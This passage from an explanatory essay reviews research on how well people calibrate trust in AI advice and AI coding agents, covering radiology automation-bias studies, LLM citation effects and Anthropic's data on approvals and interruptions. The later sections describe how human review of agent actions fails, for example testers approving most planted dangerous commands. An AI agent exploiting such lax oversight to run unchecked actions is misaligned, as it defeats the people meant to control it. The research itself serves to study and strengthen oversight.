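People without highlighting kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, so they gave it up 28.1% of the time. They gave up a wrong answer for right advice almost as often, 29.6% of the time. The researchers take the 71.9% as a sign that these people could, to a high degree, recognise wrong advice, but people who switched at random would show much the same pattern. Random switching would make the two switching rates equal, so the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers given up would add up to 100%. Only the excess over 100% suggests that people can tell good advice from bad, and it was about 1.5 points without highlighting and 8.3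 points with it. The highlighting seems to have helped, since the change in accuracy after advice differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.02).

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate overall if the person with the aid does better than either the person or the aid would alone. Neither group met this standard. Ann would meet it, with a score of 81 against the aid's 80, even though she accepted three quarters of the aid's wrong advice.

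### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two mistakes that a score like Ann's mixes together. A person may follow advice too often or too rarely, and may also follow it in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the aid, and then compare four scores:

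- R₀, the better of always following the aid and always keeping one's first answer
- R, the best expected score for a perfectly rational person who sees the case, the first answer and the advice
- Rₘ, the best score this rational person could get while following the aid at the same rate as the real person
- B, the real person's score

From these they calculate

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

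discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

For Ann and Ben, R₀ is 80. If the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement, R is 96, since both the person and the aid are wrong in the other four. The rational person would then side with the aid in 20 of the 36 disagreements, or 56%.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 75% | 33% |
| Best score at that level (Rₘ) | 89 | 88 |
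| Actual score (B) | 81 | 88 |
| Reliance loss | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.50 | 0 |

Ben relies on the aid too little, although he looked like the model user. His choice of cases is perfect, so he could improve only by switching more often. Ann relies on the aid too much and also picks the wrong cases, so telling her how accurate it is would address only part of her problem.

These verdicts depend on R, which is hard to know. If the cases contained no information about who was right, the best policy would be to side with the aid in all 36 disagreements, and Ann would count as relying too little. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds for R from the data.

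Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with an aid about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the aid's advice had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations led people to rely on the aid too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the aid too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the aid on the wrong questions.

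A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people's ability to tell right advice from wrong does not improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, without measurably improving this ability. When most advice is right, following more of it raises such a score.

Asking people for a first answer can also change how much they rely on the aid. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021) in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the aid's prediction relied on the aid at closer to the ideal rate than those who saw its prediction from the start. Researchers who use first answers to measure reliance may therefore find better reliance than the same aid would get in ordinary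 use.

### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to treating every wrong recommendation that a person follows as an error. Two identical loan applications may get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is scored by outcome, the same decision is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the aid could be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome.

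Choosing what to base the expectation on is difficult. Fok and Weld mention the aid's past record, the features of the case (for example, experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow) and the recommendation itself, if the aid is known to err mostly in one direction. People with different information can judge the same decision differently.

In the hotel review experiment, the group without highlighting had low relative AI reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues describe as severe under-reliance. But they had chosen the reviews so that the aid, normally 86% accurate, was right on only half of them. Participants in this group were right 55.5% of the time alone, so unless they could tell which advice was good, they would have done best to ignore all of it. Given the aid's actual accuracy in the experiment, they followed it too often. It is hard to say whether their reliance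 was appropriate given what they knew, because nobody had told them how accurate the aid was.

A person can overtrust an aid without being careless, like the driver who has had only good trips through roadworks. Following one wrong recommendation does not prove overtrust or carelessness. Following a long series of them can be stronger evidence, especially if other people with the same information avoided the errors, as Ben did.

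### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical researchers have tested whether people trust automated systems appropriately by planting errors in the advice they receive. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting findings. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

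| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test without deliberately wrong suggestions would not have shown the difference between them. Even the most experienced group lost nearly half its accuracy when the suggestions were wrong.

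However, the radiologists had some reason to trust the system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and an aid with 70% accuracy would have less than a 3% chance of such a start (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). The table also doesn't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made without a suggestion.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings of brain scans with and without AI. When shown scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With only nine readers, the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the drop among inexperienced readers is hard to explain without the AI.

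Appropriate trust is harder to score with real tools. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which ten readers used a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. For cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, as one would expect if they relied on it too much. But on healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. On one such image, where the marks had scores of 35 and 10, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. Perhaps they took a low score as reassurance. If so, they were using the tool sensibly in a case that the researchers had counted as wrong advice.

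### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons and cite sources, which may help people judge its advice or just make it more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an assistant that cited medical texts. The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the assistant's answer. With the assistant, the accuracy of their answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

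The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the assistant's was right, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |
| Physician switched to right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician switched to wrong advice | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

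Apparent support made physicians give up correct answers, as Chanda and colleagues warn. But it was also a fairly good sign that the assistant was right, so many of the 15 harmful switches were reasonable when the physicians made them.

If every error counts the same, distrust was a bigger problem than overtrust, since physicians rejected right advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice 17 times. The published counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have scored higher by always copying it. They may still have been wise not to, because the questions came from existing medical question sets, on which a model may do better than on new patients, and because a doctor may consider it worse to abandon a correct diagnosis than to keep a wrong one.

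People also need a way to find out when advice is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer two-option reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much people had come to rely on the model.

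When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded them 67% of the time if it had previously been right and 21% if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from a good record. Trust therefore showed resolution only with feedback. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing, so people could hardly catch the model's errors from their own knowledge. Those without feedback were in much the same position as participants in the cockpit experiments who never learned of the failures they had missed.

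An assistant that is always wrong is an extreme case that people have little reason to expect. The result is more worrying for ordinary use, where a model's errors are rarer and feedback may come months later or never.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

As well as giving advice, an AI agent carries out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. People rely on it when they let steps go ahead unchecked. Usually nobody marks the steps right or wrong, so researchers again have to work with something like the records of drivers on public roads. The most detailed data on approvals and interruptions come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in how people use it.

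Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

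Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent and move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the extra interruptions don't prove that people watch closely. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt, so the same number of corrections could produce more interruptions. The averages also don't show that the people who switch off approvals are the ones who interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the default.

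People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the person had enough help to continue alone.

A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, which the company takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. But if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Users also refuse 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

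To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. This is much better evidence of poor checking than the 97%, because every approval here was a mistake. An automated check blocked the same commands 89% of the time, though that figure would be more informative alongside the share of safe commands it blocked.

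The result is weaker evidence of overtrust because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose if something went wrong. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By then they may have concluded from dozens of harmless requests that the agent was safe, or they may have been tired. People who click through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests before the dangerous one came.

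Anthropic used these findings to justify making the automated check the default on several plans from August 2026. Records from after that date will be weaker evidence about trust, because a user who approves nothing may simply have kept the default. The check may also justify some of the reduction in human review, since people now rely on the agent and the check together.

### Overtrust, skill or a better agent

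Suppose a new user checks all 100 steps of an AI agent's task, and three experienced users, Carla, Dev and Eva, each check only 20. Everyone spots 80% of the bad steps they check. Carla has learned which steps are risky, while Dev and Eva choose steps at random. Eva's agent is newer and makes fewer mistakes than the others.

| | Bad steps in 100 | Steps checked | Bad steps that get through, on average |
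|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 5 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 5 | 20, including all the bad ones | 1.0 |
| Dev | 5 | 20 at random | 4.2 |
| Eva | 1 | 20 at random | 0.8 |

Carla, Dev and Eva approve the same number of steps by hand, so counting those approvals would not distinguish them. Of the three, only Dev lets through more bad steps than the new user, and he may be the one who overtrusts the agent.

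Better agents may explain part of the change. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the staff also gained experience over those months, and Anthropic used its own model to judge which tasks succeeded.

An experiment could test whether people check an agent less because it is more capable or out of habit. It would randomly assign new and experienced users an older or a newer agent without telling them which. If people respond to capability, they should check the newer agent less once they have seen it work. If they check both agents equally little, their habits probably no longer depend on what the agent can do.

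Researchers would also need to plant harmless errors in both risky and routine steps. Skilled users like Carla should catch most of the errors in risky steps, even though they check less overall. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design for chatbots, with plausible false statements planted in the answers and a detailed log of what users did. For agents, the log would also have to cover how users check the finished work, because experienced programmers may skip the approvals and test the code at the end. An audit of randomly chosen sessions would show how many errors remain after both the approvals and the final tests.

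Even then, as with operators who check a machine too rarely, researchers could call Dev's behaviour overtrust only if he expected fewer bad steps than there are. They would therefore have to ask him beforehand how many he expected.
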